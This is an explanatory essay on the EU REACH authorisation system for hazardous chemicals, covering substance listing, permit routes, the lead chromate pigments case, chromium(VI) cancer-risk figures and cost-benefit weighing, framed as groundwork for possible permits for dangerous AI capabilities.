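# REACH authorisation of hazardous chemicals, the 2019 lead chromates judgment, and permits for dangerous AI capabilities

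## How a chemical comes to need a permit

REACH is the European Union's main law on chemicals. The letters stand for Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals, and the formal title is Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006. Authorisation is its permit system for the most hazardous substances that industry uses. Once the European Commission, the EU's executive, puts a substance on a list called Annex XIV, companies must stop selling and using it by a set date unless the Commission grants a permit for a named use. Each permit carries conditions and a review date. For some substances, a company can get a permit by showing that exposure stays below a safe level. For most, it must show that the benefits of the use outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists.

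A ban can be called permit-by-justification if an authority lifts it only for applicants who show that their use is worth its risk and that nothing safer will do. This is demanding for applicants and for the authority, which has to decide when they have shown enough. The EU's General Court annulled one such permit, for two lead pigments, in March 2019 because, as the Court of Justice of the European Union put it in *Commission v Sweden* (2021), the Commission had erred in law when it examined whether alternatives were lacking. A legislature could in principle require the same justification from companies whose AI systems have dangerous capabilities, meaning those that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out network attacks or helping to make biological weapons. How well that would work depends partly on how the chemical version works. That process starts with the choice of substances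 that need a permit, long before anyone applies for one.

### Who has to prove what

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006) aims to ensure a high level of protection for health and the environment, allow substances to circulate freely on the EU market, and increase competitiveness and innovation. Article 1(3) makes manufacturers, importers and "downstream users" (companies that use a chemical in their own work) responsible for ensuring that what they make, sell or use does no harm. This rule is based on the precautionary principle, roughly that authorities may act on serious grounds for concern without waiting for full proof.

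*Working the System*, a study of how British American Tobacco influenced EU lawmaking, describes REACH as meant to shift the job of supplying safety data from regulators to companies, even for chemicals already in use. Article 5 of the law is headed "No data, no market". At the time, evidence was mounting that linked chemical products to cancers and to degenerative diseases of the nervous system. There is also a practical reason to give companies this job, since a company knows what it makes, in what amounts and for whom, while an authority mostly has to ask.

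The same study reports that the original plan would have forced companies to replace some of the most hazardous chemicals. Industry got this requirement weakened, partly by commissioning impact assessments that greatly exaggerated the costs. The study is mainly about tobacco, so it is weak evidence of what influenced the legislators on REACH, but its account fits the final wording. Recital 12 of REACH (the recitals give the reasons for the law) describes a system to "encourage and in certain cases to ensure" replacement, which is much weaker than a duty to replace.

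In practice the shift is also less complete than Article 1 suggests. PFAS are a family of very long-lived synthetic chemicals found in jackets, pans and food packaging. In November 2026 EU auditors complained that companies had not registered most of them, so the EU knew little about their possible dangers. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Chemikalien* (2026), a news agency report, the auditors also said that companies largely check their own compliance and that a third of EU countries carry out no inspections.

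### Permit or general ban

REACH has two main ways to control a dangerous substance, and they divide the work between authorities and companies differently. One is restriction, which the Norwegian Environment Agency's *Oktokrilen* (2026) describes as a full or partial ban on a substance that poses an unacceptable risk. Restrictions bind every company in the EU and the associated countries of the European Economic Area (EEA). The authorities have to justify a restriction, and companies don't apply for anything.

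In July 2025, for example, France proposed restricting the use in cosmetics of octocrylene, a sunscreen ingredient that is very toxic to aquatic life. The public could comment from September 2025 to March 2026. The Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) and the Committee for Socio-economic Analysis (SEAC) at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) then backed the proposal. By November 2026 the file was with the Commission, which can propose the restriction. The Commission can adopt it only after a committee of member states has considered it and the European Parliament and the Council have scrutinised it.

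Exceptions to a restriction go into the text of the ban itself, which can get very complicated. In 2023, five countries proposed a near-total ban on PFAS, covering an estimated 10,000 substances. SEAC finished its opinion on 19 November 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026) reports that the committee supports banning the whole group with exceptions for particular uses, but that gaps in the data kept it from specifying all of them. Smaller restrictions do pass, and The Brussels Times' *EU to tighten restrictions on hundreds of hazardous chemicals under updated plan* counts eleven since 2022.

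Under authorisation, by contrast, listing a substance is enough to ban it, and each company then argues for its own use. An authority doesn't have to know every use in advance or work out which ones deserve an exception, because companies that want exceptions have to request and justify them.

The lawmakers tried to keep authorisation and restriction from conflicting. Once a substance is on Annex XIV, the Commission may not add a new restriction on its use for the same hazard, although it may still restrict the substance's presence in finished articles. It also may not grant a permit that would loosen an existing restriction. ECHA therefore sometimes has to choose between the two. The solvent NMP scored high enough for Annex XIV in 2015, but ECHA's *Prioritisation assessment results of the Candidate List substances assessed* (2015) proposed leaving it off because the Commission had not yet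 decided on a restriction.

### Three aims

Under Article 55 of REACH, authorisation is meant to ensure that the internal market works well, that companies properly control the risks from substances of very high concern (SVHCs), and that these substances are "progressively replaced" by suitable alternatives where economically and technically viable. An SVHC is a chemical that the EU has officially identified as, for example, carcinogenic or toxic to reproduction. To promote replacement, every applicant must analyse what alternatives exist, how risky they are, and whether switching is feasible.

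These aims conflict because a permit keeps a product on the market and so delays its replacement, and Article 55 does not rank them. Time limits partly address this conflict. Under recital 72, the Commission should review permits after a period it sets case by case, so that alternatives are considered again.

### From hazard to candidate list

Article 57 sets the entry conditions. A substance qualifies if it meets the criteria for any of these:

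- carcinogenicity, in category 1A or 1B (broadly, known or presumed to cause cancer in humans);
- damage to the genetic material of germ cells, in the same two categories;
- toxicity to reproduction, again in category 1A or 1B;
- being persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic, meaning that it lasts in the environment, builds up in living things and poisons them;
- being very persistent and very bioaccumulative, whether or not anyone has shown it to be toxic;
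- scientific evidence of probable serious effects that give "an equivalent level of concern", judged case by case.

All of these criteria describe what a substance can do. How much of it companies use and whether anyone comes into contact with it don't matter at this stage. The last criterion is more flexible than the others. Lawmakers wrote it with hormone-disrupting chemicals in mind, but regulators have since applied it to other chemicals. In December 2025, ECHA's Member State Committee, which represents the national governments, agreed to identify the solvent n-hexane under this criterion. EU Transition Pathways' *ECHA's Member State Committee December meeting highlights* calls this the first such case based on harm to the nervous system.

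Identification starts with a dossier, which any member state may write, or ECHA may write at the Commission's request. ECHA publishes a notice inviting comments, and the other member states have 60 days to respond. If nobody comments, ECHA adds the substance to the candidate list, the official list of SVHCs that may later go onto Annex XIV. If anyone does, ECHA has 15 days from the end of that period to refer the dossier to the Member State Committee, which has 30 days to agree unanimously. If the committee fails to agree, the Commission drafts a proposal within three months and the member states vote on it.

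At this stage, the burden of proof is still on a public authority, which must show that the substance is hazardous. A company's burden comes later and concerns its own use of the substance.

The candidate list itself imposes some duties and restrictions, well short of a ban. According to Debrecen Sun's *ECHA adds two hazardous chemicals to the Candidate List* (2026), which reprints an ECHA announcement, the list reached 253 entries on 4 February 2026, some covering whole groups of chemicals. A company that supplies an article with more than 0.1% of a listed substance by weight must tell its customers how to use it safely, and consumers have a right to ask. Producers and importers of such articles have six months to notify ECHA. Suppliers of the substance itself must update their safety data sheets, and products that contain it cannot carry the EU Ecolabel.

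### From candidate list to Annex XIV

Most substances on the candidate list stay there for years without needing a permit. At least every second year, ECHA has to recommend some of them for Annex XIV. It normally gives priority to those that persist and accumulate, have widely dispersed uses, or are used in high volumes, and it recommends the highest-scoring substances first. It must also keep the number within what it can handle, so a substance can wait just because others are ahead of it.

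ECHA's *Prioritisation and Annex XIV recommendation* (2023) describes the procedure. ECHA drafts a recommendation, takes public comments for three months, receives an opinion from the Member State Committee, and sends a final recommendation to the Commission. The Commission, not ECHA, decides which substances to list and the details of each entry, according to ECHA's *Recommendations for inclusion in the Authorisation List*.

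Each entry on Annex XIV names the substance and the hazardous property that put it there. It also sets a sunset date, from which nobody may use the substance or sell it for use without a permit, and an application deadline at least 18 months earlier. An entry can set review periods for certain uses in advance, and it can exempt some uses altogether.

In the twelfth round, ECHA published a draft with five substances on 7 February 2024, took comments until 7 May, and got the committee's opinion only on 16 September 2025. The *Recommendation of the European Chemicals Agency of 18 November 2025* (2025) kept four of the five and postponed the fifth, a brominated chemical, because work towards a restriction was under way. One of the four was melamine, which ECHA had prioritised while court cases were pending. ECHA proposed an application deadline for melamine 24 months after listing and a sunset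 date 18 months after that. Even if the Commission had listed melamine on the day of the recommendation, companies could have used it without a permit until May 2029.

ECHA opened its thirteenth round on 2 February 2026, again with four substances. Two are ultraviolet absorbers for plastics and rubber, bumetrizole (UV-326) and the related compound UV-329. ECHA (2026) describes both as very persistent and very bioaccumulative, and puts the volume of each needing a permit at 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year. The other two, according to the consultancy APA Engineering (2026), are triphenyl phosphate, a flame retardant that disrupts hormones, and a chemical toxic to reproduction that helps inks set under ultraviolet light. Comments closed on 2 May 2026, and by late 2026 neither a final recommendation nor a Commission decision appears to have followed. That would be normal, since the previous round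 took 18 months from the close of comments to the recommendation. At the same speed, ECHA would make its recommendation for this round around November 2027.

### Uses that need no permit

Even when a substance is listed, companies need no permit to use it in scientific research, pesticides, biocides, motor fuels, medicines or food. Intermediates, which factories make to turn into other substances, are exempt too. So are mixtures that contain a listed substance below a set concentration, which is 0.1% by weight for persistent and accumulating substances. Member states may also make exceptions for defence.

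Many of these exemptions exist because other EU laws already regulate the uses. Uses in cosmetics and food packaging are exempt if the substance is listed only for its danger to human health, but a substance listed for its environmental effects still needs a permit. The Commission can also exempt further uses in an Annex XIV entry, provided that specific EU legislation already sets minimum requirements and keeps the risk properly controlled. These conditions are hard to meet, and in the twelfth round ECHA recommended none of the exemptions that companies requested.

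### Carrying on while the application is pending

Under Article 56(1)(d), a company that applies by the deadline may keep using or selling the substance after the sunset date until the Commission decides. A company that applies late has to stop at the sunset date and wait for a decision. The rule protects companies that applied on time from having to shut down production because officials are slow. But it sets no time limit, so an applicant can continue for as long as the Commission takes to decide, without having convinced it that a permit is justified.

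The two lead pigments, lead sulfochromate yellow and lead chromate molybdate sulfate red, are durable, brilliant colours for paints and varnishes, common on steel bridges and in yellow road markings. The Commission put them on Annex XIV by a regulation of 14 February 2012 because they cause cancer and harm reproduction. Their sunset date was 21 May 2015, so applications were due eighteen months earlier, by 21 November 2013. On 19 November 2013, two days before that deadline, the company DCC Maastricht BV applied for a permit to sell both pigments, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

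The Commission decided on the application on 7 September 2016, more than 15 months after the sunset date. During those months, DCC Maastricht could lawfully sell two listed carcinogens for the uses in its application because it had filed on time. Its customers were affected too, because a downstream user may rely on its supplier's permit if it keeps to the permit's conditions. One supplier's application can therefore cover a whole chain of businesses.

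### Why some substances get listed and others do not

Under the rules, a chemical's hazards make it eligible for the permit requirement, and its volume and how widely its uses are spread determine its priority. In *Economic interests cloud hazard reductions in the European regulation of substances* (*Nature Communications*, 2022), Coria, Kristiansson and Gustavsson tested how closely the lists follow these criteria. They took the 303 individual substances on the candidate list in February 2020 (more than the later count of entries, since one entry can cover many substances) and compared them with all 22,425 chemicals registered under REACH. They also used two expert-compiled lists that carry no legal consequences for comparison: the campaign group ChemSec's SIN list, with 999 chemicals, and the Swedish Chemicals Agency's PRIO list, with 1,938.

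They scored each substance from 0 to 1 on five measures: danger to human health (cancer, genetic damage, harm to reproduction), danger to aquatic life, tonnage, the number of EEA countries where companies made or imported it, and the amount of published research on it. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each score was related to the odds that a substance was on the candidate list (the probability that it was on the list divided by the probability that it was not).

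When listed substances were compared with all registered chemicals, the odds of listing were 184 times higher at the top of the health hazard score than at the bottom. A substance with no publications had odds 46 times lower than a very well studied one. The number of EEA countries that made or imported a substance had the largest effect, with odds 520 times lower if every country did so than if none did. Companies in the EEA neither made nor imported 144 of the 303 listed substances. The pattern was even stronger on Annex XIV, the list of substances that need a permit, and 36 of the 86 substances there had no registrant, past or present.

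This is at odds with a law that treats high volume and wide use as reasons to list a substance sooner. Coria and colleagues lean towards a political explanation, that member states propose chemicals whose listing will upset nobody because no company in Europe depends on them. Two other figures in their study make this more plausible. Only about 6% of the dossiers submitted had failed or been withdrawn, and only about 4% had gone through without full agreement among the member states. With so few rejections, most of the selection must happen earlier, when governments decide what to propose, and they don't have to propose anything. In 2013 ECHA had expected REACH to deal with 1,500 such substances.

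The study also offers a more charitable explanation, which is that listing a chemical nobody in Europe uses can stop companies from switching to it when they give up another hazardous one. Many of the proposals to list such chemicals came from Germany and Sweden, which have long pushed for stricter rules, so prevention is at least as plausible a motive as timidity.

The factor of 520 compares a substance that companies handle in every EEA country with one that they handle in none, and few real choices are between such extremes. The finding also depends on what the candidate substances are compared with. Compared with substances on the SIN list, they came from more countries, not fewer, though in smaller quantities. The health score is based on companies' own classifications of each chemical. Coria and colleagues say that their model cannot establish causes and that they cannot observe the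 bargaining behind each listing. Their count of producers does include lapsed registrations, so it covers companies that registered a substance and later gave it up. It would miss any that dropped a substance before they had to register it, perhaps because they expected a listing, and in those cases a lack of registrations would be a sign of success.

The analysis also omits restrictions, which may be its biggest gap. A widely used chemical can be missing from Annex XIV because the authorities chose a general ban instead, as they were considering for NMP. The data also end in February 2020. Two of the four substances that ECHA put forward in 2026 are used in thousands of tonnes, so either the easy cases are running out or the agency has become more willing to take on hard ones.

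## From application to decision

A company that wants to keep using an Annex XIV substance after the sunset date applies to ECHA. Two ECHA committees, RAC and SEAC, give opinions on the application. The member states then vote on the Commission's draft decision, and the Commission decides. Manufacturers, importers and downstream users may apply, alone or in groups. Even a company that uses a few kilograms needs a permit.

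The Commission grants permits for named uses, so an applicant must first decide how to define its uses. ECHA's *How to apply for authorisation* (2021), a guide for companies, gives the example of Souriau, which makes electrical connectors and applied for three uses of chromium trioxide. One covered coatings that had to exceed international standards, for instance in aircraft or mines, another coatings that only had to meet them, and the last etching composite connectors. A substitute might work for one of these uses but not another. The committees do not split a broad use into parts, so if Souriau had combined all three, a substitute that worked for some connectors could have shortened the permit for all of them. Narrow uses are easier to justify, but each needs its own set of reports, and ECHA's fee rises with the number of uses.

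### Two routes to a permit

Under the adequate control route in Article 60(2), the Commission must grant a permit if the applicant shows that it adequately controls the risk from the hazard that put the substance on Annex XIV. For human health, adequate control means keeping exposure below the "derived no-effect level", the highest exposure that should do no harm. For the environment, it means keeping concentrations in water, soil and sediment below a similar limit.

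To test for adequate control, the applicant divides the exposure by the safe level, and the result must be below 1. The applicant must also add up the results for all the tasks a worker does and all the ways the substance enters the body. If a worker breathes in half the safe amount and absorbs 60% of the safe amount through the skin, each result is below 1, but the total is 1.1, so the applicant has not shown adequate control.

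This calculation needs a safe level, and for many carcinogens scientists cannot determine one. As far as anyone can tell, less exposure to such a substance makes cancer less likely but never rules it out. Without a safe level to compare exposure with, a company cannot show adequate control however low the exposure is, so Article 60(3) excludes these substances from the adequate control route. It also excludes persistent and accumulating substances, for which a safe level would mean little because each release adds to what is already in the environment. For this second group, ECHA asks applicants to estimate how many kilograms they release each year and to show that they keep releases to a minimum.

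All of these applicants have to use the socio-economic route in Article 60(4), and so do companies whose exposures exceed a known safe level. *Socio-economic assessment and REACH authorisation*, a paper by the environmental law charity ClientEarth, argues that so many applicants depend on this route that SEAC and the analyses it examines have become central to the system.

On this route the Commission may grant a permit only if the socio-economic benefits outweigh the risk and there are no suitable alternatives. Article 60(4), as the Court of Justice of the European Union quotes it, requires the Commission to take the opinions of both committees into account and to consider:

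- the risk from the uses, including whether the proposed safety measures are appropriate and effective;
- the benefits of the use and the consequences of a refusal, as shown by the applicant or other interested parties;
- the applicant's analysis of alternatives, any substitution plan, and what third parties have submitted;
- the available information on the health and environmental risks of the alternatives.

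Article 60(5) also requires the Commission to consider all relevant aspects when assessing alternatives, including whether a switch would reduce the overall risk and whether it is technically and economically feasible for the applicant.

A substitute may work for other companies but not for the applicant. ECHA revised its guide in response to the General Court's 2019 judgment on the lead pigments, and now defines a suitable alternative as one that is safer, feasible in the EU outside the laboratory, and obtainable in practice. If the applicant cannot adopt such an alternative, the Commission may still grant a permit on the socio-economic route, provided that the applicant submits a credible substitution plan. If the applicant can adopt it, they cannot get a permit on that route. On the adequate control route, an applicant can get a permit even if a suitable alternative exists, but must still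 submit a substitution plan.

### What the applicant has to submit

Every application contains a chemical safety report and an analysis of alternatives. On the socio-economic route, it also needs a socio-economic analysis.

The chemical safety report describes each task that exposes people or the environment to the substance, the protection in place, and how much exposure remains. RAC prefers measurements to computer models, and samplers that workers wear to fixed ones. To check whether exposure is safe, applicants generally use the 90th percentile of the measurements, the level that only a tenth of them exceed. For estimating how many people will fall ill, ECHA recommends the average, since few workers face the worst case all the time. The standard model for people living nearby is cruder. It assumes that 10,000 people breathe the air found 100 metres from the source and eat only local food.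 Companies can replace these assumptions with local data, and have good reason to, since the model tends to overestimate the harm.

In the analysis of alternatives, the applicant lists other substances and processes that could do the same job and explains why each is or isn't suitable. ECHA expects the applicant to look beyond direct replacements, for instance at combinations of substances, or at a cheaper process that gives a slightly worse product. Economic feasibility depends on how a switch would change costs and revenues, not on whether the applicant could afford it. If a competitor has already switched, the applicant has to explain why it can't do the same.

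The socio-economic analysis compares continued use with the "non-use scenario", which is what would happen without a permit. The company might adopt a worse substitute, close a production line or move it abroad. The costs of that scenario count as the benefits of granting the permit, so an applicant that predicts closure can claim larger benefits than one that expects to keep operating. ECHA therefore wants a particularly thorough justification when a company says it would close or move abroad. It also asks applicants to count gains elsewhere, such as a competitor's extra sales of a safer product.

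A substitution plan, where one is needed, sets out the steps and timetable for replacing the substance.

Most of this information comes from the applicant, which wants the authorisation granted. Only the applicant knows what it would do after a refusal, and it usually knows more than any official about why a substitute failed its tests. RAC makes the toxicology easier to check by publishing its own safe levels and estimates of how risk rises with exposure, though applicants may use other values if they justify them. There is no comparable reference for what a given factory needs from a coating.

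### Ten months with the committees

RAC and SEAC have ten months from the date ECHA receives the application to give draft opinions, according to reachonline.eu's *Procedure for authorisation decisions*, a copy of Article 64. RAC assesses the risk and the measures against it, while SEAC assesses the benefits and the alternatives. National governments nominate candidates, and ECHA's Management Board appoints one or two from each country to each committee. In July 2026 the governments' representatives endorsed a compromise text for a new law on the agency. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would let each government nominate up to four candidates for each committee, and would let the committees adopt some opinions without discussing them in a full session.

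Early in these ten months, ECHA publishes broad information on the uses and invites anyone to submit information on alternatives by a set date. An applicant may black out trade secrets in the public version if it justifies each deletion. This is reasonable, but it can leave the maker of a rival product unsure what performance it must match. The committees can send the applicant written questions, usually allowing three to four weeks for a reply, and SEAC can ask outsiders for more information. The committees can also hold a "trialogue", a meeting with the applicant and the third parties who submitted information.

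An application for HBCDD, a flame retardant, shows what outsiders can add. The applicants accepted that a substitute would work but said that there was not yet enough of it and that it still needed testing and certification. After hearing from third parties in the consultation and the trialogue, SEAC concluded that the substitute would be ready sooner, and it recommended a shorter permit than the applicants requested.

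The consultation probably works best in cases like this, where somebody sells the alternative and wants customers. If the alternative is a process change that nobody sells, there may be no one with both the knowledge and the motive to write in. ChemSec complains that applicants do not always provide accurate and comprehensive information on alternatives, and that SEAC lacks clear and appropriate criteria for judging whether an alternative is feasible. ChemSec is a campaign group and hardly neutral, but one would expect the first problem when applicants assess their own alternatives. An ECHA factsheet lists the application, the consultation, and further information from applicants and interested parties as the basis for the committees' opinions, but does not list measurements by ECHA itself.

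The applicant then has two months to comment on the draft opinions, though ECHA does not expect new data. The committees take up to two more months to adopt the final versions. Doyle (2025), head of an ECHA risk management unit, said in the presentation *Authorisation and Restrictions* that the agency delivers its opinions within the legal deadlines.

### The Commission and the member states

The opinions do not bind the Commission. ECHA's secretariat wrote in a 2016 paper that neither committee is designed to make policy judgements, and deciding whether a benefit is worth a risk to someone else's health is partly a policy judgement.

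The Commission has three months from receiving the opinions to prepare a draft decision. The member states then vote on the draft in the REACH Committee by qualified majority, which requires 55% of the governments, representing 65% of the EU's population. According to ECHA, the vote and formal adoption generally take at least another three months. Article 64 sets no deadline for the final decision.

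Even if everyone is on time, these steps can take 20 months: ten for the draft opinions, four for comments and final opinions, and six for the Commission and the member states. The application deadline can be only 18 months before the sunset date, so a company that applies on the last day may need the rule on pending applications.

The Commission publishes a summary of each decision, which can be very brief. On 20 February 2026 it allowed Doureca, a Portuguese company, to use chromium trioxide for etching and chrome-plating plastic car parts until 1 July 2030. The summary gives no reasons beyond the two conditions of Article 60(4) (European Commission, 2026). Anyone who wants the reasoning has to read the decision and the committees' opinions. The Commission may also grant only part of what a company requests, as it did for Egal, another chromium trioxide user, on 4 February 2026, according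 to a separate notice (European Commission, 2026).

### Conditions and review periods

A permit holder must normally work as its application described. If a company told RAC that it uses a closed system with extraction fans, it has to keep using them. RAC, SEAC or the Commission can add conditions, such as regular measurements of workers' exposure, better protective equipment or reports on the search for substitutes. The Commission can also cap the quantity. For the lead pigments, it allowed DCC Maastricht to sell up to 2,100 tonnes of the yellow and 900 tonnes of the red a year. The Commission has usually adopted the conditions that the committees recommended, but it has sometimes added to them or left some out. Under recital 70 of REACH, companies should also reduce exposure as far as technically and practically possible, even once they have a permit.

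Every permit has a review period. ECHA's *RAC and SEAC agree jointly on the main principle for the length* (2013) announced that the committees would recommend a "short", "normal" or "long" one. In practice these have meant four, seven and twelve years. The pigment permit ran for four years from the sunset date for two of its uses and for seven years for the other four.

The length of the review period depends mainly on how soon a substitute is likely and how much the committees trust the application. They tend to recommend a short period if a substitute is likely soon, or if the data on exposure or alternatives leave serious doubts. A company can hope for twelve years if it replaces its equipment very rarely, if a substitute would need lengthy approval (as aircraft parts do), or if the remaining risk is low, the benefits are high and neither is likely to change within a decade. ECHA warns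 applicants that the period may be shorter than the time they need to switch, because the review also checks their progress.

To continue after the review period, the holder must submit a review report at least 18 months before it ends. If the report arrives in time, the permit stays valid until the Commission decides whether to change or withdraw it. The report must always contain an updated analysis of alternatives. A company that submitted a substitution plan must also report its progress and justify any missed steps. It should also compare actual events with the predictions in its application, which gives SEAC a rare chance to check those predictions. The committees then handle the report much like a new application. REACH does not limit the number of renewals, so a company can hold its permit for as long as it can justify renewing it.

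The Commission can also reopen a permit early if the risks or benefits have changed or new substitutes have appeared. It must withdraw a permit if the EU later bans the use under its law on persistent organic pollutants.

### Suppliers that apply for their customers

A supplier's permit can cover a whole chain of customers, as DCC Maastricht's did, while a downstream user's permit allows the supplier to sell the substance only to that user. For a small workshop that cannot write its own socio-economic analysis, a supplier's permit may be the only realistic way to stay in business. It can also be cheaper overall, because one team of experts prepares one application instead of hundreds.

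The drawback is that the supplier has to describe workplaces it does not run. If there are only a few, it can describe each one. ECHA also allows applications that cover up to several hundred unnamed sites, where the supplier collects data at a limited number of them and argues that the others are similar. RAC then has no measurements from most of the workplaces it is assessing, so it cannot tell whether their ventilation works as well, how their workers do the job, or how much exposure varies between sites. It can only judge the supplier's argument that the measured sites are representative. ECHA asks applicants to report how many customers answered their surveys and whether they chose the measured sites at random. A low response rate or non-random selection could leave out workshops with poor ventilation, which have little reason to volunteer.

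Getting the data is hard even for a supplier that tries. Past applicants told ECHA they had no legal power to make customers answer, and that fewer companies responded further down the supply chain. Some distributors would not name their customers for fear the supplier would start selling to them directly. Competition law also prevents rivals from sharing sensitive figures, so in some joint applications even the lead company could not see all the raw data behind its own file.

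Alternatives raise the same problem, since one customer may be able to switch while another cannot. ECHA tells suppliers to leave out the uses of customers who can switch, but a supplier first has to know which customers those are, and it loses sales by leaving them out. On the other hand, the committees may judge a joint or broad application by the weakest company it covers, which gives companies with good controls a reason to apply on their own.

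A supplier can reduce the uncertainty by applying only for customers who meet a strict standard. When Dow's German subsidiary applied for a permit for customers to clean industrial parts with trichloroethylene, a solvent, it limited the application to closed machines that met a set industry standard. RAC then knew the minimum equipment at every site, whoever the customers were. Customers with older machines would have had to upgrade them or apply for permits themselves.

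ECHA has also suggested splitting the application. The supplier would apply for its own use and for the companies that mix the substance into products, and separate applications would cover the companies that use those products. Nobody had tried this by 2021. In 2025, Doyle still listed supplier applications among the system's difficulties, because the committees need more detail than companies can easily pass along the supply chain.

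Customers who rely on a supplier's permit must notify ECHA within three months of their first delivery, so for many sites ECHA first learns who is using the substance after the Commission has granted the permit. ECHA keeps a register of these notifications and shares it with the national authorities.

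## Weighing benefits against risk to health

On the socio-economic route, a company has to show that the benefits of using a substance outweigh the risk. To compare a factory's profits with a worker's lung cancer, applicants express both in euros. They estimate how many extra people will fall ill if the use continues, multiply that number by a monetary value for each case, and compare the total with what society would lose if the Commission refused the permit.

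For a carcinogen without a safe level, the first step is a multiplication:

*expected extra cases = workers exposed × exposure × risk per unit of exposure × share of a working life covered*

The estimated number of extra cancers from a single factory is usually less than one. If it is 0.1, ten such factories would together cause about one extra case, and nobody could predict which factory it would come from.

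### Cancers per microgram

RAC has published a risk figure for chromium(VI), the form of chromium that makes both chromium trioxide and the two lead pigments carcinogenic. ECHA's *Establishing a reference dose response relationship for carcinogenicity of hexavalent chromium* (2013) gives 4 extra lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers for each microgram of chromium(VI) in a cubic metre of air. This assumes they breathe that air for eight hours a day, five days a week, for 40 years. For people who live nearby, the figure is 29 per 1,000, because the calculation assumes they breathe the air around the clock for 70 years.

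The worker figure comes from studies of two groups of chromate workers, in Baltimore and Painesville in the United States. Lung cancer risk roughly doubled among workers whose total exposure was equivalent to 12.5 micrograms per cubic metre for 40 years. About 5% of men in the EU die of lung cancer, so doubling the risk adds 50 deaths per 1,000. Dividing 50 by 12.5 gives 4 deaths per 1,000 for each microgram per cubic metre.

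That division assumes that risk is proportional to exposure, however low the exposure. RAC acknowledges that this may overstate the risk at the low end, since research on how chromium(VI) causes tumours suggests that the relationship is not linear. It kept the assumption because it could not rule out that chromium(VI) causes cancer by damaging DNA, in which case there might be no safe dose. RAC also applies the figure to chromium compounds that barely dissolve, although it expects them to be less dangerous.

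Another cautious assumption gives companies a reason to collect better data. Only fine particles reach the deepest part of the lung. If a company measures all the dust workers inhale without separating out the fine particles, RAC treats all of it as fine, which can raise the risk estimate.

The figure covers only cancer. Applicants have to separately assess a substance's other listed hazards, such as harm to reproduction from the lead pigments.

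### The price of a death

For the second step, SEAC publishes reference values. ECHA's *Reference willingness-to-pay values for monetising chemicals health impacts* (2023) values a premature death at €4.7 million to €6.6 million in 2024 prices. It adds €540,000 for the illness itself, so a fatal cancer comes to between €5.24 million and €7.14 million.

These values come from surveys of what people would pay to reduce a risk. In March and April 2014, researchers questioned about 3,400 people aged 45 to 60 online, in the Czech Republic, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. They told respondents that the chance of developing cancer within five years was 25 in 1,000, and asked them to choose between options that lowered it by up to 5 in 1,000 or improved the odds of survival. If people would pay an average of €5,000 each to cut their risk of dying by 1 in 1,000, a thousand of them would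 together pay €5 million to prevent one expected death. That total reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not what anyone would pay to save a particular person.

SEAC warns that such values are hard to elicit and must be interpreted carefully, but considers them the best available. Applicants may use other values if they justify them and also show the result with SEAC's. Surveys can disagree a lot. The first set valued a case of very low birth weight at €167,000 to €538,000, while a later OECD project put it at €531,000 to €1 million. The range for a premature death looks narrow by comparison and probably understates how uncertain the value is.

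### An invented example

Suppose a factory exposes 100 workers to 1 microgram of chromium(VI) per cubic metre throughout their shifts, and applies for a 12-year permit. The expected number of extra deaths is 100 × 1 × 0.004 × 12/40, or 0.12. At SEAC's values, this comes to about €630,000 to €860,000. For simplicity, the example leaves out non-fatal cancers, treatment costs, people living nearby, and discounting, which would reduce the value placed on cancers that appear decades later.

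The company says that without a permit it would close the line, at a cost to society of €10 million. The benefits then outweigh the risk by more than ten to one. Changing the exposure and the number of workers gives these results:

| Workers | Micrograms per cubic metre | Expected deaths | Value of the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.012 | €63,000–86,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.12 | €630,000–860,000 |
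| 100 | 5 | 0.6 | €3.1–4.3 million |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.2 | €6.3–8.6 million |
| 1,000 | 5 | 6 | €31–43 million |

The benefits outweigh the risk when the losses from a refusal are larger than the value of the deaths, shown in the last column. If the losses are €10 million, only the factory in the bottom row fails this test. At that level of losses, a factory with 100 workers would break even at an exposure of roughly 12 to 16 micrograms, and a factory with an exposure of 1 microgram would break even at about 1,200 to 1,600 workers.

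The claimed losses can also be wrong by a lot without changing the result. If the company had exaggerated tenfold and the true loss was €1 million, the original factory would still pass. At €700,000, the result would depend on which of SEAC's two values for a death was used.

### What society would lose

The benefits of a permit are the losses that a refusal would cause. An ECHA checklist of these losses includes the profits lost by the applicant, its suppliers and its customers. Economists measure a producer's loss by "producer surplus", roughly what it earns above the cost of making the product. Lost sales would overstate the loss, because a company that stops producing also stops paying for materials and energy.

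Even lost profit can overstate the loss to society. If the invented factory makes €5 million a year, its owners would lose €60 million over 12 years. But if competitors in the EU took over its customers after two years and earned just as much from them, society would lose only €10 million. The owners could also sell the machines or invest their money elsewhere. An applicant that counts its full profit for the whole review period assumes that none of this would happen.

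SEAC therefore needed a common rule for how much lost profit to count. Chemycal's *Minutes of the 49th meeting of the Committee for Socio-economic Analysis* (2020) records that the committee asked ECHA's secretariat to develop its proposed approach further. An ECHA agenda (2021) then listed a paper on the approach for the committee to agree on.

Job losses need similar treatment. Most workers who lose their jobs eventually find new ones, so the cost to society is mainly the income they lose in the meantime and any lasting damage to their careers, which is much less than 12 years of wages.

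Relocation is different, because profits and jobs that leave the EU are a loss to the EU even if someone abroad gains as much. The result therefore depends on whose gains are counted. If a British factory closes and its customers switch to a Dutch one, Britain loses the whole profit, but Britain and the EU together may lose very little.

Applicants are also supposed to subtract what sellers of safer alternatives would gain from a refusal. According to ChemSec's *Lost at SEA*, socio-economic analyses often ignore or misrepresent the effect on these companies. Applicants have little reason to look for such gains and may not have access to the figures. The suppliers have the figures, but can only contribute them if they know about the consultation. ChemSec has asked ECHA to advertise consultations in the trade press and at fairs, and to let suppliers sign up for notices about particular substances.

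### Two steel companies

Tata Steel uses chromium trioxide to coat steel at its Trostre works in Wales. It applied to ECHA in April 2019, while the United Kingdom was still in the EU, and RAC and SEAC completed their opinions in June 2020. After Brexit, the decision passed to the British government, which kept the REACH test in national law. The minister responsible granted a permit until the end of 2027 in *Authorisation Decision* (Churchill, 2022). She accepted SEAC's estimates of a health cost of about €40,000 over the review period and benefits of more than €100 million in avoided losses of profits and jobs, about 2,500 times the health cost.

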